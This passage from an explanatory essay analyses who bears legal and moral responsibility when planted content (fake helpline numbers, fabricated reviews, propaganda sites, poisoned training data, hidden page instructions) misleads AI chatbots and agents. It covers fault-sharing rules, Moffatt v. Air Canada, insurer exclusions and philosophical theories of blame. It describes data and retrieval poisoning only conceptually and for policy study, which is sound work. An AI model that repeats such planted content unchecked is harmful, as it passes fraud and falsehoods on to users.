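Bublick replies that dividing fault with criminals can in effect cancel the duties that courts have created. In the earlier fake helpline calculation, checking phone numbers would prevent $600,000 of losses a year and cost the developer $300,000 to run. If the developer owed victims only 20% of those losses, it would pay at most $120,000 in compensation, so it would save money by skipping the check. If it owed 90%, skipping the check could cost it $540,000.

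The percentages can also mislead, because almost any carelessness looks minor next to a deliberate crime. A company that is 20% to blame may have been able to prevent the whole loss. Reducing the damages it owes does not make the criminal pay, and it leaves most of the loss with a user who was even less at fault. Section 14 applies only to defendants who are already liable, so a company that took reasonable care owes nothing.

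Even where courts accept section 14, it may not cover planted content. In the Restatement's example, a driver deliberately rams a car that has a defective airbag. The airbag's maker does not have to pay the driver's share, because airbags protect against crashes in general, not specifically against attacks. An AI company could similarly argue that it was careless about accuracy in general rather than about planted content. The user should therefore identify a precaution aimed specifically at people who plant content, such as checking whether a phone number belongs to a fraudster.

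A larger obstacle is that the Restatement leaves room for different rules on pure economic loss, fraud and defamation, which are the main issues in cases 1 and 2. Section 14 fits case 3 better because the harm there is physical illness. Article 13 of the EU product liability directive has a similar effect for defective products.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision about a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said that passengers could travel first and apply within 90 days, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied within days and got no refund.

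Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot. It also found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

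The decision gives some support to people who, like Moffatt, lose only money and deal directly with a business. But it does not bind other courts, and the law scholar Steve Hedley described it as low-level and "only rather superficially analyzed" in a 2024 post to an academic mailing list. Nobody had planted the false answer, and the airline knew its own refund policy. The decision names no outside supplier of the chatbot, so it does not show how a deployer and a developer should share a loss.

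### Dividing the companies' share

Suppose the 20% in the $10,000 example is split between a travel agency that deployed the chatbot and the developer of its model. If the agency chose which websites the chatbot searches and included open forums, a court might put 15% on the agency and 5% on the developer. If the agency only bought access to a model with built-in web search, the court might reverse those shares because the developer chose the sources.

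Under several-only liability, the user would have to sue both companies to collect $2,000. Under joint liability, the user could collect $9,000 from the agency alone, and the agency could then seek contribution from the developer. Even an agency that only bought access would have chosen the supplier, decided what the chatbot could be used for and had a chance to test it. It would also be the company the customer knows.

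In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, published a non-binding statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The law firm Freshfields quotes the taskforce as saying that a developer, a deployer or both are "highly likely" to be liable when an AI system acting autonomously causes foreseeable harm. A developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. This suggests that the developer would probably be liable in case 5, where the agent acts alone and the attack is a known danger. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that developers of general-purpose models would not usually be liable for harms further down the chain that they could not foresee.

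Schneier on Security argues that the law should treat AI systems as agents of whoever deploys them, just as it treats human agents. Under English law, employers can be liable for their employees' wrongs even if the employers were not at fault. But according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce thinks this rule cannot apply to AI systems because they are not legal persons. A claimant normally has to show that the company was at fault.

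An exception applies to duties that an organisation cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. As the law firm Mills & Reeve explains, a hospital that uses a faulty diagnostic tool cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, but it can claim a contribution from the developer. A travel agency's duty to its website visitors is unlikely to be this strict.

### When the user is careless

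Relying on an AI answer is not careless in itself. In *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit*, O'Shea (2025), a writer for the New Zealand organisation Consumer NZ, describes using Google to check a suspicious email. The AI Overview said the sender's address was a legitimate one for Android security alerts, and only small print at the bottom warned of possible mistakes. O'Shea then asked Google's press office, which confirmed that the address was not Google's, but most users cannot check with the press office. It would be harsh to call someone careless for believing the result of a search they made as a precaution.

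Courts are likely to consider how much was at stake, how easily the user could have checked, and whether anything should have made the user suspicious. The taskforce gives the example of someone who follows an AI-planned driving route despite knowing it is dangerous and a safer one exists. Their compensation would probably be reduced. The traveller in case 2 does nothing unusual by calling the number, but paying the supposed airline in gift cards would be careless. Freshfields notes that reductions are more likely in a commercial setting, so a professional travel agent who made the same mistake might bear a larger share of the loss.

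The tribunal in *Moffatt* saw no reason why customers should check one part of a company's website against another. That reasoning helps a customer who relies on the airline's own chatbot, but it helps the traveller less, because an airline's website is a better source for its phone number than another company's chatbot. In case 5, the user's share of the loss would grow if they had turned off the agent's approval requests before giving it a payment card.

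The user's carelessness mainly reduces what the companies owe. English courts do not let fraudsters pay less because their victims were too trusting, and US courts generally agree. In case 1, the accountant never used the AI tool, so has no fault that could reduce the damages.

### What warnings and terms can shift

A specific warning can shift more of the loss to the user than a general one. A traveller who ignored the warning "Check this number on the airline's website before you pay anyone" would bear more of the blame than one who saw only a notice that AI can make mistakes.

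Terms of service are a contract, and can limit compensation or send disputes to private arbitration. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 stops businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence, and other terms bind consumers only if they are fair. US courts enforce limits and arbitration clauses more readily, but usually require evidence that the user had a chance to see the terms and agreed to them. A company also has to produce the terms it relies on, and Air Canada never showed the tribunal the contract it cited.

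Terms cannot bind people who never agreed to them. The accountant has no contract with the AI company, so a limit on compensation in the company's terms does not apply to the accountant's claim. A warning may still affect how readers understand an accusation, which matters in defamation. In case 3, if a customer buys the patch for a parent who then falls ill, the parent has not accepted the pharmacy's terms either. The developer is in a weaker position than the pharmacy, because the pharmacy's customers may never see the developer's terms or warnings unless the pharmacy passes them on.

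### Indemnities between companies

Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* points out that contracts between developers and deployers often settle who bears a risk, and that this is harder to decide when no contract exists. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI offered business customers indemnities (promises to cover their losses) for certain copyright claims over AI output, but these do not cover losses from a false phone number or a defamatory answer.

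An indemnity can shift the loss away from the party that a court found more at fault. Suppose a court assigns 15% of the fault to the developer and 5% to the travel agency, but the agency has promised to cover any claim arising from its chatbot. The agency then pays both shares. If the developer has instead promised to cover the agency, but only up to the $3,000 the agency paid in annual fees, the agency pays the rest of its own share.

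The user can still sue either company, because a contract between the two does not reduce the user's rights. If the travel agency has promised to indemnify the developer but goes bankrupt, the developer has to pay its own share.

### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Businesses usually expect their insurers to pay claims like these. Older policies often covered AI risks because nobody had excluded them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and certain other wrongs, including defamation. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) also describes a broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley.

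| Exclusion | What it removes | Most relevant test cases |
|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, defamation and similar wrongs | 1, 3 and perhaps 5 |
| ISO CG 40 48 | Defamation and similar wrongs only | 1 |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage under product cover | 3 and perhaps 5 |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | AI-related claims under directors', professional and fiduciary policies | 2 |

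The ISO exclusions change little in case 2, because general liability policies do not normally cover purely financial losses. A travel agency would claim under its professional liability policy, where Berkley's exclusion applies. That exclusion also applies to a policyholder's failure to identify content that a third party made with AI, so an agency could lose its cover because the planter used a chatbot to write the fake pages. Another insurer, Hamilton, has excluded claims "in any way involving" generative AI, according to the law blog Policyholder Pulse.

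Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use these exclusions. Insurance Journal reported in July 2026 that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms, but that some might charge extra for AI risks instead. No leading court decision has interpreted the exclusions. A court would have to decide, for example, whether an illness caused by a useless patch arose from the pharmacy's chatbot or from the patch.

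Insurance exclusions matter most when the deployer is small. If a court orders the pharmacy to pay $300,000 and its insurer refuses to cover it, the customer may collect only what the pharmacy owns. This gives the customer a reason to sue the developer as well, since a large developer can pay without insurance.

For small frauds, the victim's bank may be a more important source of compensation than any of these companies. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. A traveller who paid the sham fee this way could get the money back without proving that the AI company did anything wrong, and the AI company would pay nothing.

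## Moral arguments about who should answer for the harm

A UK bank that refunds the sham fee in case 2 may have done nothing wrong. It pays because a regulator decided that banks should carry the cost of this kind of fraud. Asking who is responsible can therefore mean three different things:

- Blame: who did wrong and so caused the harm?
- Prevention: who had a duty to try to stop it?
- Cost: who should bear the loss?

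In case 2, the blame, the duty to prevent the harm, and the cost may fall on three different parties: the fraudster, the developer that could have checked the number, and the bank. In case 4, a foreign government is to blame for the election articles, and AI companies may have a duty to keep them out of answers. Who should pay is hardly an issue there, because few readers lost anything that could be refunded.

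In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) draw on the philosopher Joel Feinberg to argue that blame requires both a fault and a harm that the fault caused. If a developer ignores an airline's warning about a fraudster's phone number but nobody calls the number, the developer has failed in its duty, but there is no loss to blame it for. Cooper and colleagues also note that a society may hold people accountable who are not to blame, because they have money or can explain what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with legal liability, and so consider only who has to pay.

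### Only the deceiver is responsible

In their book *Causation in the Law* (1959), H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to describe how ordinary people pick out the cause of an event. A fire needs oxygen, but most people would name the dropped cigarette. As Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, explains, Hart and Honoré gave a special place to "free deliberate and informed" acts. If one person creates a situation and another deliberately exploits it, people treat the second person as the cause, even if the exploitation was likely. An AI company could build an argument on this:

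1. People should answer only for harm they cause.
2. Someone who freely and knowingly exploits a situation causes the resulting harm, and whoever created the situation does not.
3. The planter freely and knowingly exploits a weakness in an AI system.
4. Therefore only the planter should answer for the harm.

The chatbot's answer and the traveller's phone call both come after the planter's act, but neither shifts responsibility away from the planter, because the answer is not a human choice and the traveller does not know the truth.

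Two people can each be fully responsible for the same harm. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) discusses a suspect who used a hostage as a shield and a police officer who shot at the suspect and killed the hostage. The officer acted freely and carelessly enough to be civilly liable, yet the suspect was still criminally responsible for the death. Likewise, the guilt of the person who planted the manipulative content does not excuse a careless developer. Courts have limited the rule that a later person's free act relieves an earlier person of responsibility for a similar reason, since a burglar's crime does not excuse a night watchman who fell asleep.

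A defender of the argument could reply that responsibility has to stop somewhere. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Honoré notes that if everyone who made an outcome possible shared it equally, a student's exam success would belong as much to the parents, teachers and doctor as to the student. That is a good reason to give the planter most of the blame. But others may still have had a duty to prevent the harm, or may have to pay for it. Honoré accepts that people can be liable for harm they did not cause, as employers are for their employees' wrongs.

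The argument also depends on the order of events. With retrieval, the company usually builds its system first and the planter exploits it later. With pretraining, the planter publishes first, and the developer then decides what to collect and filter. If the developer makes that decision carelessly, the planter's act can hardly count as intervening between the decision and the harm, because it came before both.

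### Whoever controls the system must guard it

1. Anyone who controls a system that others could turn against people must take reasonable care to prevent this.
2. AI companies choose the data their models learn from and the sources their tools search.
3. Therefore AI companies must take reasonable care to guard against planted content.

Tanya Goodin, who runs an ethics consultancy, makes a similar argument in Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025). Social media companies have long said they are not publishers, but Goodin thinks AI developers cannot use this defence, because they build the chatbot and choose its training data.

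Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, objects in the same article that a chatbot's text depends heavily on the user's prompts, so he finds it hard to see how an engineer could be liable for it. His objection is reasonable when a user tries to get propaganda out of a chatbot, as NewsGuard did with some of its test questions. It is weak in case 2, where the traveller asks an ordinary question and has no influence over which number the chatbot gives.

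Nobody controls everything an AI system does, but a duty of reasonable care does not require complete control. Dog owners cannot predict everything their dogs will do, but they still have to hold the lead. The argument also applies to other parties, to the extent that they have control. A forum's operators decide who may post, and the pharmacy in case 3 decides which products its chatbot may recommend.

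### Whoever profits should accept the risk

This argument would make companies pay even when they have been careful:

1. Whoever profits from an activity that puts others at risk should bear the losses it causes.
2. AI companies profit from answers that draw on public text.
3. Anyone can publish public text, so planted falsehoods are a normal risk of the business.
4. Therefore AI companies should bear the losses that planted falsehoods cause.

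Schneier also argues that a company would be liable for mistakes in its summaries if it hired people to write them. If it could escape that liability by using AI, it would have a reason to replace those people with a cheaper, less accountable system. Schneier accepts that some AI services might become unprofitable if companies were liable for their mistakes.

One objection is that users gain too. Someone who has received a thousand useful answers for free has a weak case for saying that the company takes all the benefit and leaves them all the risk. Profit is also an awkward test of responsibility. A charity could offer a free chatbot that gives out the same fraudulent phone number, and the traveller would be just as badly off.

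The company can reply that it already repays its users with useful answers, but it cannot say this to the accountant in case 1, who may never have used the product. The argument for making the company pay is therefore more persuasive for bystanders than for users. The company could also spread the cost of such injuries across its customers through its prices. The argument is only about who should bear the cost, so a careful company can compensate the accountant without accepting blame.

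### Whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply should pay

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this idea famous in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Honoré's encyclopedia entry attributes a version of it to the American judge Richard Posner.

1. Both accidents and precautions cost money, and the law should keep the total low.
2. If the loss falls on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, that party has a reason to take every precaution worth its cost.
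3. An AI company can often avoid the harm from planted content more cheaply than its users can.
4. Therefore the company should often bear the loss.

The third premise depends on the facts. In the earlier fake helpline example, a chatbot gave out 100 million phone numbers a year, and an automatic check cost $400,000, including users' wasted time. If every user instead spent 30 seconds checking the number, it would take them about 833,000 hours a year, worth $12.5 million at $15 an hour. But if only one user in 50 were about to give card details, and only those users checked, it would take about 16,700 hours, worth $250,000, which is less than the automatic check costs. Those users would need to know when checking matters, so the cheapest precaution may be a warning from the company at that moment.

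A more serious objection is that the cheapest avoider may be the victim. The accountant could type their own name into several chatbots every month and report any false accusation, at almost no cost. But it would be unfair to make the accountant bear the loss for failing to do this, because people should not have to keep checking the internet for lies about themselves. Calabresi answered objections of this kind by treating justice as a limit on the search for lower costs, so a cheap solution can still be unacceptable.

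### Users must check what they rely on

1. People should check important claims before acting on them.
2. AI companies warn users that answers may be wrong, and checking is often easy.
3. Therefore users who do not check should answer for their own losses.

*The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) supports part of this argument. It holds that users need subject knowledge and critical judgement more than skill at writing prompts. But it also holds that no single party is responsible for AI output, and that an institution shares responsibility if it lets unverified answers into important work. A pharmacist who recommends the patch in case 3 to a patient because a chatbot praised it has a much stronger duty to check than the patient does.

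Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) point out in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* that companies advertise their chatbots as knowledgeable but put the warnings where users easily miss them. Recognising a subtle error may also take expertise, which is often what the user hoped to get from the chatbot. Checking a planted claim may not help, because the user may find it on ten other sites that the same person set up.

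Defenders of this argument can answer that users should at least check what is easy to check, such as an airline's phone number, and that seems right. But when checking is harder, making users responsible can turn them into what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. An article on AIhub adds that people in this position quietly correct many errors before they do damage, which makes the system look more reliable than it is.

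### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "many hands" for a problem in government. When many officials contribute to a bad decision, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the same problem in computing.

In Case 3, for example, a seller invents the patch, an agency writes the reviews, several sites publish them, a developer's system ranks them and a pharmacy runs the chatbot. The engineers who designed the ranking never saw the reviews. The sites' moderators may have seen them, but did not know that a chatbot would turn them into health advice. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes how each party in such a chain can reduce its share of responsibility by pointing to the complexity of the system. When the content was planted, each party can also point to whoever planted it.

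Nissenbaum also warned against blaming the computer, which she compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. "The AI was fooled" is a similar excuse, because it describes what happened but omits who left the system easy to fool.

Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, argue that machine learning has made the problem worse because companies build products on models that other companies trained. If the developer never stated what its model was suitable for, it may share the blame when a pharmacy uses the model for medical advice. But they consider tracing such harms a technical challenge that people can address. In case 3, everyone would find it much harder to blame someone else if the company recorded which pages its tool used and a contract stated who checks health products.

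### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), he argued that manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products but cannot fully control a machine that learns, so society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

When an AI model invents an accusation, Matthias's description may fit, because nobody intended the falsehood and the developer may have taken every reasonable precaution. A planted accusation is different because the person who planted it knew it was false and wanted people to believe it. That person is to blame even if nobody can find them, just as a burglar is to blame even if the police never identify him.

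A gap in responsibility can still appear if an AI tool turns a truthful post about someone being questioned by police into a claim that the person went to prison. The poster did not make that accusation, and if the developer was also careful, nobody may be to blame for it.

*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) lists gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Roughly, these mean that nobody is to blame, nobody can explain what happened, nobody answers to the public, or nobody takes on the task of prevention. Identifying whoever planted the content closes only the first gap. The accountant may still get no explanation, especially if the model learned the accusation in training. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) suggests that companies could design systems to disclose the assumptions behind their answers, which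 would help explain the harm but not compensate for it.

So harm from planted content usually has a wrongdoer, but one who is hard to reach, and that calls for a different solution than harm with no wrongdoer. Blaming someone else in the planter's place would be unjust. It is not unjust to decide who should pay when the planter can't be reached, and leaving the loss with the accountant is one such decision.

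### A duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose a legal duty that would apply before anyone suffers a measurable loss. They are concerned about "careless speech", meaning answers to factual questions that sound authoritative but contain errors, leave out important context, rely on a single viewpoint or give no sign of uncertainty. One such answer may do little damage, but over time people repeat the errors, developers train new models on them, and it becomes harder for a society to know what is true.

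Wachter and colleagues searched EU law for duties to tell the truth and found them in particular sectors, such as advertising and scientific research, but found no general duty that would cover AI companies. Laws on defamation and product safety deal with more immediate injuries. The researchers therefore want AI companies to have a duty to minimise careless speech. Companies would have to use varied and representative sources, report publicly on how they do so, and involve the public when a subject is contentious. The researchers compare AI models to libraries and archives, which have duties to keep accurate records and preserve different accounts.

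They did not design the proposal mainly for planted content, and they distinguish careless speech from deliberate disinformation. But one of their main criticisms is that language models tend to treat a claim as true because it appears often, and someone who floods the web with copies of a lie is counting on this. The criticism fits pretraining better than retrieval, where a single page, such as Germain's hot-dog article, can be enough if the system ranks it highly.

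The duty would be most useful in case 4, where existing law gives misled readers almost nothing. It would add less in case 2, because establishing which phone number belongs to an airline doesn't require a new theory of truth.

### Companies as judges of truth

To resist planted content, a company has to decide which sources to trust. If the law requires this, a few companies will have a reason and an excuse to decide what millions of people read.

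True claims can look like part of a manipulation campaign. Suppose residents of a small town post that their tap water smells of fuel before any newspaper has covered the problem. The posts come from new accounts, and many use the same words because neighbours copied each other. A filter that looks for coordinated campaigns might remove them all. The same could happen to a minority group's account of its own history if few established sources mention it.

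Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a free-speech researcher, tells Index on Censorship that heavy restrictions on chatbots would reduce the variety of views people can find. The magazine also reports that Chinese officials have tested AI models to remove criticism of the government. A duty to tell the truth would be dangerous in a country where the government decides what is true.

Wachter and colleagues share some of these worries. They warn that chatbots already spread majority accounts at the expense of minority ones, and that safety filters can stop a model from discussing past violence against an ethnic group. They respond that no company or government should be the only judge of truth. The duty would concern how a company selects and justifies its claims, without imposing one official version of the facts.

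This answer helps, but people who plant content can exploit it. A propaganda network can present itself as a neglected point of view, and a company that has to represent different views must decide whether this one is genuine.

A narrower duty, to resist manipulation, would avoid part of the problem. A company can find out whether one owner runs fifty websites, or whether a page contains hidden instructions, without deciding whether the page is true. It can also pass on a weakly supported claim if it describes the evidence honestly. In the water example, the tool could answer that several residents have reported a smell and that it found no official test results. The company would still face some difficult judgements, but it already makes them whenever it ranks one page above another. A legal duty could at least require it to explain its criteria and let people challenge them.

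### What propaganda requires of each party

In case 4, blocking known propaganda sites only partly solves the problem, and preferring reliable sources does not help if none of them has covered the subject.

Citing a false story cautiously can also mislead. In the 2025 study of chatbots and the Pravda network, only four of the 34 answers that cited the network's sites used them to support a false claim. But according to *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, about a third of the others presented the sites as part of "conflicting reports". Such answers respect variety only superficially, because they tell the reader that two sides disagree but not that one of them is a propaganda network.

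The researchers recommend warnings when a search finds little reliable information, and more openness about how chatbots use sources, both of which AI companies can provide. Others need to supply the missing information. The researchers want search companies to work with reputable news organisations on neglected subjects, and call for more support for journalism and research. In case 4, election officials could publish a clear record of how they stored and counted the ballots, which a chatbot could then cite.

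None of these people is to blame for the false articles. An AI company is not at fault for the lack of newspaper coverage, but it can be at fault for answering confidently despite it. The study also gives a reason not to exaggerate the danger: public alarm about disinformation can reduce trust in reliable media and increase support for repressive policies.

### Two comparisons

The five positions are easier to judge when one fact changes and the rest stay the same.

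In the first comparison, fifty websites state that the accountant went to prison, and an AI tool repeats this. In one version, a rival secretly paid for all fifty. In the other, a local newspaper confused two accountants with the same name, and the other sites copied the story in good faith.

In both cases of the second comparison, a chatbot gives a traveller a fraudster's phone number. In the first case, the airline had given the developer proof four days earlier that the number was false. In the second, the developer had checked the number against the airline's official website, but the fraudster had hacked it minutes before.

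The table shows whom each position would hold responsible.

| Position | Paid lie | Honest error | Warned developer | Developer that could not have known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the deceiver | The rival | Nobody | Only the fraudster | Only the fraudster |
| Control | AI company, if it was careless | AI company, if it was careless | Developer | Not the developer |
| Profit | AI company | AI company | Developer | Developer |
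| Cheapest avoider | Probably the AI company | Probably the newspaper | Developer | Probably the airline |
| Users must check | The client, who would find the same lie elsewhere | The client, who would find the same error elsewhere | The traveller | Nobody, since checking would not have helped |

The rival deserves far more blame than the newspaper, but the accountant loses the same client either way. The AI company's duty is also similar in both versions, because the fifty websites all trace back to one source, and a tool that looked for independent confirmation would have found none.

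Wachter and colleagues give an example of an honest error that may have spread into AI answers. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote much of the Scots-language Wikipedia by using a dictionary to replace English words one at a time. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots, it treated the language as English with an accent. They see this as the same kind of harm, although they did not prove that the Wikipedia pages caused ChatGPT's error.

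Deliberate lies call for some extra precautions. A newspaper that learns of its mistake will probably correct it, but a rival who planted a lie may buy fifty more websites to spread it. A company that finds a planted lie should therefore expect it to return in a different form.

The second comparison counts heavily against the view that only the deceiver is responsible. That view excuses both developers, although one of them had proof of the fraud and four days to act, and so shares the blame for the traveller's loss. The profit argument also treats the developers alike, by making both pay. This is easier to defend because the argument concerns only who bears the cost, but the careful developer could fairly complain that no reasonable precaution would have saved it from paying.

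The risks a developer could not have known about also change over time. Cooper and colleagues observe that programmers once dismissed many errors as inevitable "bugs", but that the same errors came to look careless once better tools for finding them appeared. Planted phone numbers have likewise become harder to excuse as unforeseeable since the press first reported on them.
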